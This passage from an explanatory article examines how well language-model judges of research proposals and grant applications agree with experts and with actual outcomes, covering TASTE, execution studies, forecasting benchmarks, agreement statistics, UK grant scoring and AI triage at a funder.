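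The labels also come from a narrow group. All ten researchers belonged to either Constellation, a safety research centre, or MATS, a fellowship programme, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Other researchers' scores support those labels, but people in the same community may share opinions that safety researchers elsewhere would reject. The proposals cover only empirical AI safety, and the researchers judged them as projects for a four-month fellowship. A model might judge proposals in another field, such as chemistry, better or worse than it judges these.

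On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* raised a different objection, that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments but the models could not. A co-author replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking than from an imitation discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion.

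The paper's data support the narrower wording. When confident researchers scored two proposals for different questions at least two points apart, they matched outside researchers 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after. The 59% isn't directly comparable with Fable 5's 60%, because it comes from a different set of pairs and from unrevised scores. Still, it gives little reason to think that Fable 5 would do worse than a researcher working alone.

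Another reader worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. Both might have judged differently with more time and a search engine, particularly on novelty.

### Proposals that models had already filtered

TASTE may also make model judges look worse than they are, because the scaffold used models to select its proposals. A model grader kept the best of every four drafts. Opus 4.6 then rated how closely each of the 20 remaining drafts resembled the human-written proposals, and a model agent used these ratings to choose three that were both good and varied. A model then picked the best of ten polished versions of each. This selection removed many of the proposals that a model could recognise as weak, so the remaining differences in quality were largely ones the graders had missed.

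Statisticians call this range restriction. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) describes it in military recruitment, where researchers want to know how well a test predicts job performance among all applicants but can observe only the recruits the test helped select. The low scorers are missing, so the test looks less useful than it is. In an illustration from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a correlation of 0.88 falls to 0.15 within the selected group.

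A small example shows how the same thing could happen to a model judge. Suppose a model and a panel of experts both rank eight proposals, with 1 as the best:

| Proposal | Model's rank | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 8 |
| G | 7 | 4 |
| H | 8 | 7 |

The model agrees with the experts on 21 of the 28 pairs, or 75%. After it discards its bottom four proposals, it agrees with the experts on three of the six pairs among the remaining four (A, B, C and D), or 50%. The model's judgement hasn't changed, but making the first cut already drew on most of its useful knowledge.

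The two-point gap may not protect TASTE from this, because the model may miss a difference in quality that experts find obvious. Larger differences are often easier to judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5's accuracy at comparing chatbot answers rose from 66.3% on the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% on the largest. But in the example, four of the six remaining pairs are at least two places apart in the experts' ranking, and the model still gets only two of them right.

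Filtering can lower agreement among people as well. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define the reliability of a single reviewer as

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance in scores due to real differences between proposals and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to everything else. If $\tau^2$ is 9 and $\sigma^2$ is 16, reliability is 0.36. If a filter leaves proposals so alike that $\tau^2$ falls to 1, reliability drops to 0.06, although the reviewers are as careful as before. In real data from two US organisations that review grants, Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.34 across all applications, and zero among roughly the best two-thirds. So the 53% agreement in the first round of TASTE may partly reflect how similar the proposals were. The models probably lost more than the researchers did, because the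 graders removed differences of the kind that models notice.

How much this lowered the models' scores is unknown. Opus 4.6, which did the filtering, scored 45% on TASTE, which is consistent with this explanation but also with guessing. A side experiment suggests that the graders did not share the researchers' judgment. If they had, their filtering should have produced proposals that researchers liked better. But when Baig and colleagues had researchers compare the scaffold's proposals with ones that Opus 4.6 had written without it, each side won about half the time. However, those researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time and had no discussion stage, so they could have missed a real improvement. A proper test would have researchers and models judge a random sample of the original 80 drafts per question.

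Until someone runs that test, how to interpret the 60% depends on what the judge is used for. A developer who wants to discard the worst of 80 raw drafts may get better accuracy than TASTE suggests. But filtering with one model and then having another pick the winner is almost exactly the situation TASTE measures, so a developer who does this should expect little help from the second model.

The final choice among decent options also proved hard in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper and ranked them before any had been run. Their first choices were the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would have been, but Kanke could not show that they beat taking the experiment each model had written down first. Three language models, two of them also among the six tested, judged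 which experiment was most valuable after seeing the results, so the study does not directly compare models with experts. TASTE has the opposite limitation, since it treats experts' preferences as correct without checking how any project turned out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which scored by results, found that the best model was better than human experts at designing experiments.

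## The case for judging proposals by their results

*TASTE* and the validation studies before it all treat the experts' preference as the right answer. Other researchers object that an expert who has only read a proposal doesn't know whether it will work. The expert's score is partly a forecast, and where the forecast is wrong, a model that reproduces it will be wrong too. On this view, researchers should test both experts and models against the results of carrying out the proposals.

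The objection doesn't apply to every quality. If experts can't follow a plan, the plan is unclear, whatever the experiment later shows.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The most direct test followed from a 2024 study by Si and colleagues. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) $300 each to write one idea, and compared these ideas with their program's 49 top-ranked ideas on the same topics. The lead author also picked a third set of 49 AI ideas by hand. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, partly so that other people could carry them out later. In 298 reviews, 79 reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

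In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the higher scores meant better research. They recruited 66 researchers to carry out the ideas, and 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and worked for 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each handed in code and a short paper, which four or five of the 58 expert reviewers then reviewed blind.

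The table compares the average scores for the same ideas, on scales from 1 to 10, before and after execution.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| Change | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
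| Change | −1.05 | −1.76 | −1.88 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four qualities before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on each quality, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. When each project counts once, chance could explain all four of the final gaps. Some gaps become significant if every review counts as independent evidence, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

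The effectiveness scores come closest to a forecast that can be compared with its outcome. Before execution, reviewers predicted how well each method would work, and afterwards other reviewers graded how well it had worked. The average prediction was almost exactly right for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas. On the second review form, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, while a 3 means roughly level with them. A model judge that agreed perfectly with the first reviewers would have overrated the AI ideas by the same amount.

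Predictions about individual ideas were also poor. The correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to do worse. These figures are very uncertain, because with 24 projects a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Each score also averages only a few reviews, which adds noise that pulls correlations towards zero. The experts may therefore have had some ability to predict which ideas would succeed, but the data don't justify treating their scores as ground truth.

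Changes made during execution explain little of the fall. The researchers made about three changes per idea in both groups. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned evaluation by people with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had impressed a reviewer because native speakers would judge the output. In the finished study, a language model judged it instead, and a reviewer criticised the paper for this. But leaving out all six projects doesn't change the result.

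Si and colleagues found a better explanation in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

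Less effort on the AI ideas may also have contributed to the fall, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on them and 113 on the human ideas. However, reviewers rated the code for both groups equally good and the papers about equally faithful to the original plans. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about proposals from current models.

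### Forecasting which idea works better

If expert scores are forecasts, researchers can compare them with other forecasts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from published papers and removed the results. The task was to say which method had won on more of the source paper's benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores).

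Wen and colleagues asked five experts to judge each of 45 pairs on NLP topics and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. Even the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached only 60.0%. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs. With a tool for searching earlier papers, this model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. When the more mathematically complex method lost, the experts often wrongly chose it and the fine-tuned model did not.

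This is the clearest example of how a judge can agree with experts and still be inaccurate. A model judge that copied this panel's verdict on every pair would have had perfect agreement with experts but an accuracy of only 48.9%. Agreement within the panel was itself only a little above chance. Each expert matched the majority on 75% of pairs, while five people guessing at random would each match their own majority about 69% of the time.

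The comparison is small, and the pairs were hard. The model beat the panel by seven pairs. Its accuracy was 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but the experts did not judge that set. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and they might do much better with easier pairs or more time.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% on the full set, and OpenAI's o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues describe this as random guessing, but they showed each pair in both orders and marked the model wrong unless it chose the same method both times. Random answers would score 25% under this rule, so a model that scores near 50% may have some skill but answer inconsistently.

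The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model on 33 comparisons from the execution study, each between a new idea and an existing method, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). The outcomes were unpublished at the time, so the model could not have memorised them. But with so few comparisons, the true accuracy could be from about 47% to 78%, and always picking the existing method would also do well if most new ideas failed.

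*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a larger follow-up, supports the same conclusion with 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards. A small fine-tuned model picked the higher-scoring method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But leaderboard entries often come from different teams, so a method may score higher because its team tuned it more carefully. Wen and colleagues paired only methods from the same paper for this reason.

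Newer general models can forecast some experiments without fine-tuning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine learning programs. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, for 69%. The predictions from Opus 5.5 accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve roughly 70% of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large changes.

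These ideas were much narrower than most research proposals. The models had the program's current score, its code, and the planned edit. A proposal for a new study gives a forecaster much less information.

Experts are better than models at judging when their predictions are reliable. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested predictions of experimental results in the natural sciences, found that experts were right about 20% of the time and that a few models did slightly better. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models could not tell these questions apart. Someone choosing proposals could use experts' judgments of predictability to decide which of their predictions to trust.

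### Journals and citations as the answer key

Few fields can carry out hundreds of proposals to see which succeed, so some researchers use the publication record instead, which is plentiful and free. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) condensed 120 recent management articles into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods and findings. Judges placed each pitch in one of four tiers, and the correct tier was determined by the standing of the journal that had published the article.

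| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 general models, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| The same 48, majority vote on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
| Four models fine-tuned on earlier publication decisions | 55.0% to 59.2% |

The general models' 31% average reflects poor score calibration more than an inability to rank pitches. Six of the 11 models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues asked three leading general models to choose the better of two pitches, the models were right 74% to 79% of the time. A fine-tuned model reached 84%.

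Whether a journal's standing counts as a result is also debatable. Editors and referees decide where an article appears, so the answer key is still expert opinion, though from people who had read the whole article. The pitches omitted the methods and findings, which presumably influenced those decisions a great deal. The fine-tuned models learned to recognise what prestigious journals publish. Gong and colleagues say this is not the same as "ground-truth quality" and warn that such models may inherit a preference for incremental work.

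Citations record the reaction of a much larger group. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to train SciJudge, the model used to judge likely impact in *Night Science*. They built about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations than the other. On 1,000 test pairs, the best version of SciJudge identified the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training.

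SciJudge's skill carried over to other measures. It chose the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference, and the one with more online attention in 86.3% of another set of pairs. Training also helped when both papers had links to the same professor, so famous names don't explain the whole improvement.

However, all three measures show how people received a paper, and they could correlate either because good work is popular or because fashionable topics are. SciJudge also reads the abstracts of finished papers, which often state the results. Its accuracy may not carry over to proposals, which have no results yet.

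Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that SciJudge would favour. A panel of three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody carried the ideas out, so the evidence that the ideas were better is again the opinion of model judges.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried to assign outcomes to ideas that nobody had carried out. The ideas were supposed to draw only on literature from before June 2023. Jiang searched the next 30 months of papers for close matches and scored each idea by its most successful match, using citations and acceptance at a leading conference. An idea without a match scored zero. Ideas from a program that searched the literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for ideas from one that did not. A model judge rated the two sets almost equally,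 at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

This method favours ideas in crowded fields, where there are more papers to match. It also gives an original idea that nobody pursued the same score as a worthless one, zero. Jiang acknowledges both limitations. The negative correlation between these scores and model-rated novelty ($\rho$ = −0.29 for the program with literature search) is therefore partly a product of the method. The language model's training data also extended to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers that the model's ideas were meant to anticipate.

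### Experiments depend on who runs them

A measured experimental result is harder to dispute than a citation count, but it depends on who carried out the proposal as well as on the proposal itself. Liu and colleagues object that execution "mixes ideation with implementation skill". In the execution study, only one researcher carried out each idea. Averaging over 19 or 24 projects evens out some of the differences in skill, but a single poor result doesn't show whether the idea or its execution was weak.

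Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas to measure how much the implementer affects the results. The results were nearly the same for 58 of the ideas. Many of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left important choices to the implementer, such as which extra data to use. In other cases, one model stopped training too early. Most research proposals leave far more open than a planned change to an existing program, so the person who carries them out probably matters more.

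One remedy is to use the same implementer for everyone. In TasteVal, human experts and models describe experiments to the same coding program, which writes and runs the code without being told who sent the instructions. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, the participants could learn from each result before planning the next experiment, which is not possible when judging a proposal.

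### Ideas without outcomes, and failures worth having

Judges help decide which proposals are carried out, and the rest never produce results. If a funder supports only its panel's ten favourites, the results can show how many of the ten fail, but not how many rejected proposals would have succeeded. A model judge that preferred a rejected proposal therefore can't be proved right. Published papers have the same gap, because they cover only methods that someone thought worth trying and then worth reporting.

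Even a known outcome can be a poor measure of a proposal. A study with a one-in-ten chance of a major discovery may be an excellent choice, yet it will usually fail. A well-designed experiment can also be useful because it rules something out. Researchers can allow for long odds by asking judges for probabilities and checking them over many proposals. If a judge gives 50 proposals a 10% chance each and about five succeed, the estimates were accurate on average. The value of a negative result is harder to measure.

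Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *SCHOLAREVAL*, argue that predicting which of two ideas will score higher is too narrow a way to evaluate research ideas, because authors also need to know what is wrong with a proposal and how to improve it. Their system searches the literature for evidence for and against each proposed method and suggests changes. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on forecasts alone when the goal is to improve a proposal, but a laboratory choosing ten proposals out of thousands still needs to know which are likely to work.

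### How a study could settle a disagreement

Suppose a human panel prefers proposal A and a model judge prefers proposal B. To find out which is right, someone has to carry out both proposals, then do the same for many such pairs. Pairs on which the panel and the model agree can't show which judges better, because both will be right or both wrong.

The proposals would have to be new, because Si and colleagues released their data in 2025 and current models may have been trained on the results. Otherwise it would be easy to reuse the original proposals for the 43 executed projects, which already have expert scores and results. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a collection of laboratory experiments for testing AI forecasts, avoids this problem by hiding each outcome until the forecaster has committed to a prediction.

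The organisers would also have to collect verdicts from the panel and the model judge before any work began. They would then choose proposals at random from those on which the two disagreed, and include some that both had rejected, to see whether both had missed good ones. Several teams would carry out each proposal without knowing who had favoured it. The organisers would fix the measure of success in advance and report experimental results separately from reviews of the finished papers, because reviews would reintroduce expert opinion.

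Such a study would be expensive. If the model judge is right in 70% of disagreements, the study needs about 47 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. That is 94 projects if no proposal appears twice. With one researcher per project, at the hours and pay rates of the execution study, the projects would take about 9,700 hours and cost about $250,000, before computing and review costs. If the judge is right in only 60% of disagreements, the study needs about 194 pairs and would cost roughly $1 million.

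Luck in execution raises the cost further. If the better proposal produces the better result only 80% of the time, a judge who is right in 70% of disagreements will appear to be right in

$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.62$$

or 62% of them. The study then needs about 134 pairs instead of 47. Having several teams carry out each proposal reduces this noise, but it also multiplies the work.

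Automation could make it manageable to test many proposals in machine learning. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that takes a batch of written ideas, has a language model write the code for each, runs the experiments and returns the benchmark results. Some runs fail because the code has bugs, so a study using such a program would have to count those separately from ideas that were tested properly and didn't work.

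## How much agreement with experts is enough

Few proposals are ever carried out to see how they turn out, so most decisions about model judges still depend on whether the judges agree with experts as much as experts agree with each other. Whether this is a fair test depends on why experts disagree.

### If experts make independent mistakes

Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each expert picks it with probability $p$, whatever the other experts do. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

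$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Let a model judge pick the better proposal with probability $q$, also independently. It agrees with a single expert at the rate

$$m = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

As long as experts do better than guessing, $m$ equals $a$ only when $q$ equals $p$. The usual test therefore works under these assumptions, because a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is exactly as accurate as one expert.

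A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other can appear far more accurate than they are. In the study by Artiles and colleagues, participants agreed with each other 58% of the time, which implies that a typical participant's accuracy is $p = 0.70$, since 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. GPT-5.5 agreed with single participants 68% of the time, and solving $0.68 = 0.70q + 0.30(1-q)$ implies that its accuracy is $q = 0.95$. The same assumptions imply that GPT-5.5 should match the majority of five participants 80% of the time, and it matched them on 8 of the 10 pairs.

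But the 68% has a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 80%, which is consistent with any accuracy from 60% to 100%. At 54% agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of only 60%, which is worse than a participant's. At 80% it has no solution, because a participant is wrong 30% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a single participant only 70% of the time.

That calculation also treats the 58% as exact, although it comes from the same ten pairs. If participants' true rate of agreement were 62%, the judge's 68% would imply an accuracy of 87%. If it were 54%, no judge with independent errors could reach 68% except by luck. Small errors in measuring human-human agreement therefore cause large errors in the judge's estimated accuracy, especially when experts agree only slightly more often than chance.

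### When the judge and the experts follow the same cue

A larger sample would fix the wide interval but not the assumption of independence. Imagine that one proposal in each pair reads more fluently and that fluency has nothing to do with quality. Each expert picks the more fluent proposal 70% of the time, and the model judge picks it 95% of the time. The algebra is the same as before, with "more fluent" in place of "better", so every agreement figure stays the same too:

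| | Everyone judges quality | Everyone follows a worthless cue |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 58% | 58% |
| Judge agrees with one expert | 68% | 68% |
| Judge agrees with a majority of five | 80% | 80% |
| Expert picks the better proposal | 70% | 50% |
| Judge picks the better proposal | 95% | 50% |

No amount of agreement data can distinguish between the two columns. Real cues are seldom worthless, but a weak cue does nearly as much damage as a worthless one. For example, if the more fluent proposal is also the better one in 60% of pairs, the judge's accuracy is 59% and the expert's is 54%.

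Experts do seem to use such cues, as Wen and colleagues found with mathematical complexity. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a subtler case. A panel compares a study of AI-driven news in a little-spoken language, for which no dataset exists, with a study in English that already has data and preliminary results. The panel can reasonably call the English study more feasible. But if panels keep choosing the study that is more ready, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A model judge that also rewards readiness would agree with the panel, but their agreement would not be evidence of which question was more worth asking.

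Models may pick up these habits from experts. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, one researcher warns that if agents trained on the same material write and review applications, the system will measure how well those agents imitate what funders rewarded before.

Independence also fails if there is no single better proposal. Suppose 70% of experts care most about importance and 30% about tractability, and each applies their own standard without error. Where the two standards conflict, two experts drawn at random again agree 58% of the time. A judge with an apparent accuracy of 95% would then be very good at predicting what the majority prefers, which is useful to know but isn't the same as being right. The disagreements that Baig and colleagues recorded for TASTE suggest that experts do differ in their standards to some extent.

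One way around the problem is to test judges on pairs with a known answer. If a change clearly damages a proposal, the original is better whatever a panel thinks of either version. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed six proposals submitted to a UK research council, affecting qualities such as the funding, the timeline and the team's competence, and checked whether model reviewers detected the changes. A reviewer that worked through each proposal section by section detected significantly more changes than one that read it in a single pass. However, six proposals is a very small sample, and spotting an impossible timeline is much easier than choosing between two sound plans.

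### Why accuracies from different studies don't compare

Even where experts and judges do err independently, an accuracy of 75% in one study can describe a worse judge than 65% in another. Take a judge that picks the better proposal 80% of the time and experts who do so 70% of the time. The judge's measured accuracy depends on how researchers turn the experts' opinions into an answer key:

| Answer key | Judge's agreement with it |
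|---|---|
| One expert | 62% |
| Majority of three experts | 67% |
| Majority of five experts | 70% |
| Three experts, unanimous pairs only | 76% |

The judge is the same in every row. A majority of experts is right more often than a single expert, so a good judge disagrees with it less often. Keeping only the pairs on which all the experts agree reduces label errors further but discards 63% of the pairs.

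Ties can distort the figures even more. The formula for $a$ assumes that everyone picks a winner, so $a$ can't go below 50%. Yet the two researchers in the study by Ma and colleagues agreed on 44% of comparisons, or 81% if we exclude those that only one of them called a tie. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to compare a figure that includes these ties with one from another study that excludes them.

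When experts filter the pairs, accuracy usually rises because they keep the ones with a clear winner, but filtering by models, as in TASTE, can lower it.

The last difference is the spread of quality among the proposals. If quality follows a bell curve and a judge's errors are as large, on average, as the real differences between proposals, the judge picks the better of two random proposals 75% of the time, and two such judges agree 67% of the time. If the spread of quality is half as wide and the judge's errors stay the same size, these figures fall to 65% and 56%.

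The range of quality among grant applications may already be narrowing. *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that AI-assisted writing raises the "quality floor" of applications but not the ceiling. If so, human reviewers and model judges will both agree less than they used to, even though neither has become worse.

An LLM judge's accuracy means little unless we know how often humans agree with each other on the same pairs, with the same labels and the same treatment of ties. The choice of agreement measure also matters, because a judge can match experts closely on one measure and hardly at all on another.

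### Matching the scores without matching the order

In the clearest demonstration, *Beyond Better Ideas* (October 2026), Chen, Pradhan and colleagues collected 70 one-page proposals from 35 student teams, some of which worked with an AI assistant. Each team answered one of 20 set questions in natural language processing or machine learning, such as how to predict a paper's citation count, and submitted a revised version a week later. Human reviewers and four model judges scored every proposal from 1 to 5 overall and on five separate qualities, then ranked the proposals that answered the same question. For the ranking, each model saw the proposals along with its own earlier scores and comments.

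The table compares each judge with the average of the human panel.

| Judge | Mean absolute error | Signed bias | Spearman's $\rho$, scores | Kendall's $\tau$, rankings | Same best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewer | 0.57 | – | 0.58 | 0.57 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | +0.23 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | −0.83 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | +0.03 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 50% |
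| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | +0.34 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's average than an individual reviewer's were, but it ranked the proposals less well. Qwen was the most extreme case, with nearly the same error as a reviewer (0.58 against 0.57) but rankings almost unrelated to the panel's. It chose the same best proposal as the panel on 6 of the 20 questions, about as many as random picks would match. Someone who checked only the size of the errors would have concluded that Qwen could replace a reviewer.

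This is possible because the panel's averages didn't vary much. For overall quality, their standard deviation was about 0.55 points. A judge that gave every proposal the panel's overall average, without reading any of them, would miss by about 0.44 points, less than GPT-4.1's 0.48 across all six ratings. GPT-4.1 came fairly close to giving every proposal the same score. It gave 60 of the 70 proposals an overall score of at least 4, and its average of 3.86 is what sixty 4s and ten 3s would produce. Scores this uniform can be close to the panel's without helping anyone choose between proposals.

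Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error in the table, nearly all of it because it scored too harshly, but its scores followed the panel's ranking slightly better than GPT-4.1's did. Adding 0.83 to every score would remove its bias, while no such correction exists for Qwen.

In the human row, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues compare each reviewer with an average that includes the reviewer's own scores, which makes the reviewers look better on every measure. If two reviewers give a proposal 2 and 4, for example, each is only 1 point from the average, although they are 2 points apart. GPT-4.1 has lower error despite this advantage, but some of its deficit in ordering may come from the calculation. The effect could be large. If three reviewers gave unrelated scores, each reviewer's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of the three, which is the figure in the table.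 The paper doesn't give the number of reviewers per proposal, so readers can't correct for this.

The ranking results also rest on small groups. Each question had an average of 3.5 proposals, including each team's original and its revision, so part of the task was telling a first draft from a second. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the average reviewer on the best proposal is equivalent to three questions out of 20. They look even closer on another measure in the paper. GPT-4.1 put 80.5% of pairs in the same order as the panel, compared with 83.1% for individual reviewers, but this measure excludes every pair that either side tied.

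None of this makes Qwen an adequate judge, and the distinction between scoring and ordering doesn't depend on which models are current. Agreement can also differ between groups of proposals, and GPT-4.1 favoured the AI-assisted ones more than the panel did.

### Evidence from UK grant applications

Student exercises are easy to rank, but funders have to rank applications that took months to write, and they seldom release the unsuccessful ones. For *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) got access to 2,267 applications from four UK funding calls in 2023. Two calls were from the Economic and Social Research Council and two from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), both part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder.

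To protect confidentiality, the team worked on a computer that UKRI controlled and kept offline. This limited them to six small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, the best of which was Google's Gemma 3 27B. The models read only the vision and approach sections of each application. Gemma scored each application ten times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and the team averaged the scores.

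At UKRI, outside reviewers score each application from 1 to 6. Applications with good scores go on to a panel, whose members score them again before meeting. The table gives average rank correlations over the four calls.

| | With the experts' average | With one expert | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma and reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gemma and panellists | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

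In the first row, Gemma's correlation with a single reviewer is 0.19, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers, so Gemma does slightly worse than another reviewer would. Gemma's 0.26 is a correlation with the reviewers' average score, so it can't be fairly compared with 0.24. If errors in the scores are also independent, a reviewer's correlation with a proposal's real merit is the square root of 0.24, or 0.49, and Gemma's is 0.38. With bell-curve scores, the reviewer would pick the better of two proposals 66% of the time and Gemma 62%.

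Thelwall and colleagues also calculate how often Gemma would pick the application with the higher average reviewer score, and get 57% to 61%. They call this a modest improvement on guessing but say it may be comparable to existing procedures, given how much experts disagree.

Gemma did much worse against panellists, who agreed with each other far more than the reviewers did. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists interpret the scale more consistently. Another explanation is that every panellist had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, while Gemma had not. The panel stage also includes only shortlisted applications, which narrows the spread of quality. The panellists' agreement of 0.38 is therefore a poor guide to how often independent experts would agree, and Gemma fell short of it partly because it lacked information the panellists had.

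A stronger model with fuller input may well do better. Gemma 3 27B is well behind the strongest current systems, and it wasn't given the sections on the team or the budget, although it was instructed to assess them. But more text may not help. An earlier study of 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994 found that the same model's correlation with experts was 0.33 when it was given only titles and summaries and 0.24 when it was given full texts. The sample is too small to be sure that the difference is real, but if it is, the model's agreement with experts depends little on a close reading of the methods.

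### Using a judge to reject the weakest proposals

A correlation of 0.26 could be useful in one job and harmful in another. Suppose a funder discards the applications that a model scores lowest, and the model's correlation with the reviewers' average is 0.26, like Gemma's. With bell-curve scores, the funder would lose the following share of the applications that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth:

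| Share discarded | Lost when the model chooses | Lost when chance chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 20% | 9% | 20% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |

Discarding the lowest-scored tenth of applications would remove few of the best ones, but discarding the lowest-scored half would remove almost a third of them. Even if the judge's correlation with experts were twice as high, discarding half would still remove 15% of the best applications.

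One small UK funder, the EPSRC-funded cybersecurity research network CRANE, used an AI tool to reject half of its applications before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). CRANE (2026) had invited proposals in June for about £580,000 of pilot projects, with grants of up to £50,000. After an outcry from academics, it promised to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October.

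CRANE told applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment. The same paragraph of the call document said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could fairly have taken this to mean that a person would see every proposal, because the panel could only rank proposals it received. The tool may have been more accurate than Gemma, but it would have had to be far more accurate to reject half of the proposals safely, and a funder needs to establish that accuracy before it rejects any.

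*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a more cautious approach, piloted by the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain. The foundation uses language models to find applications that are unlikely to succeed, and people then quickly review those applications in case the models were wrong. A model's mistake then mostly wastes a few minutes of someone's time, provided that the reviewers don't simply defer to the model.

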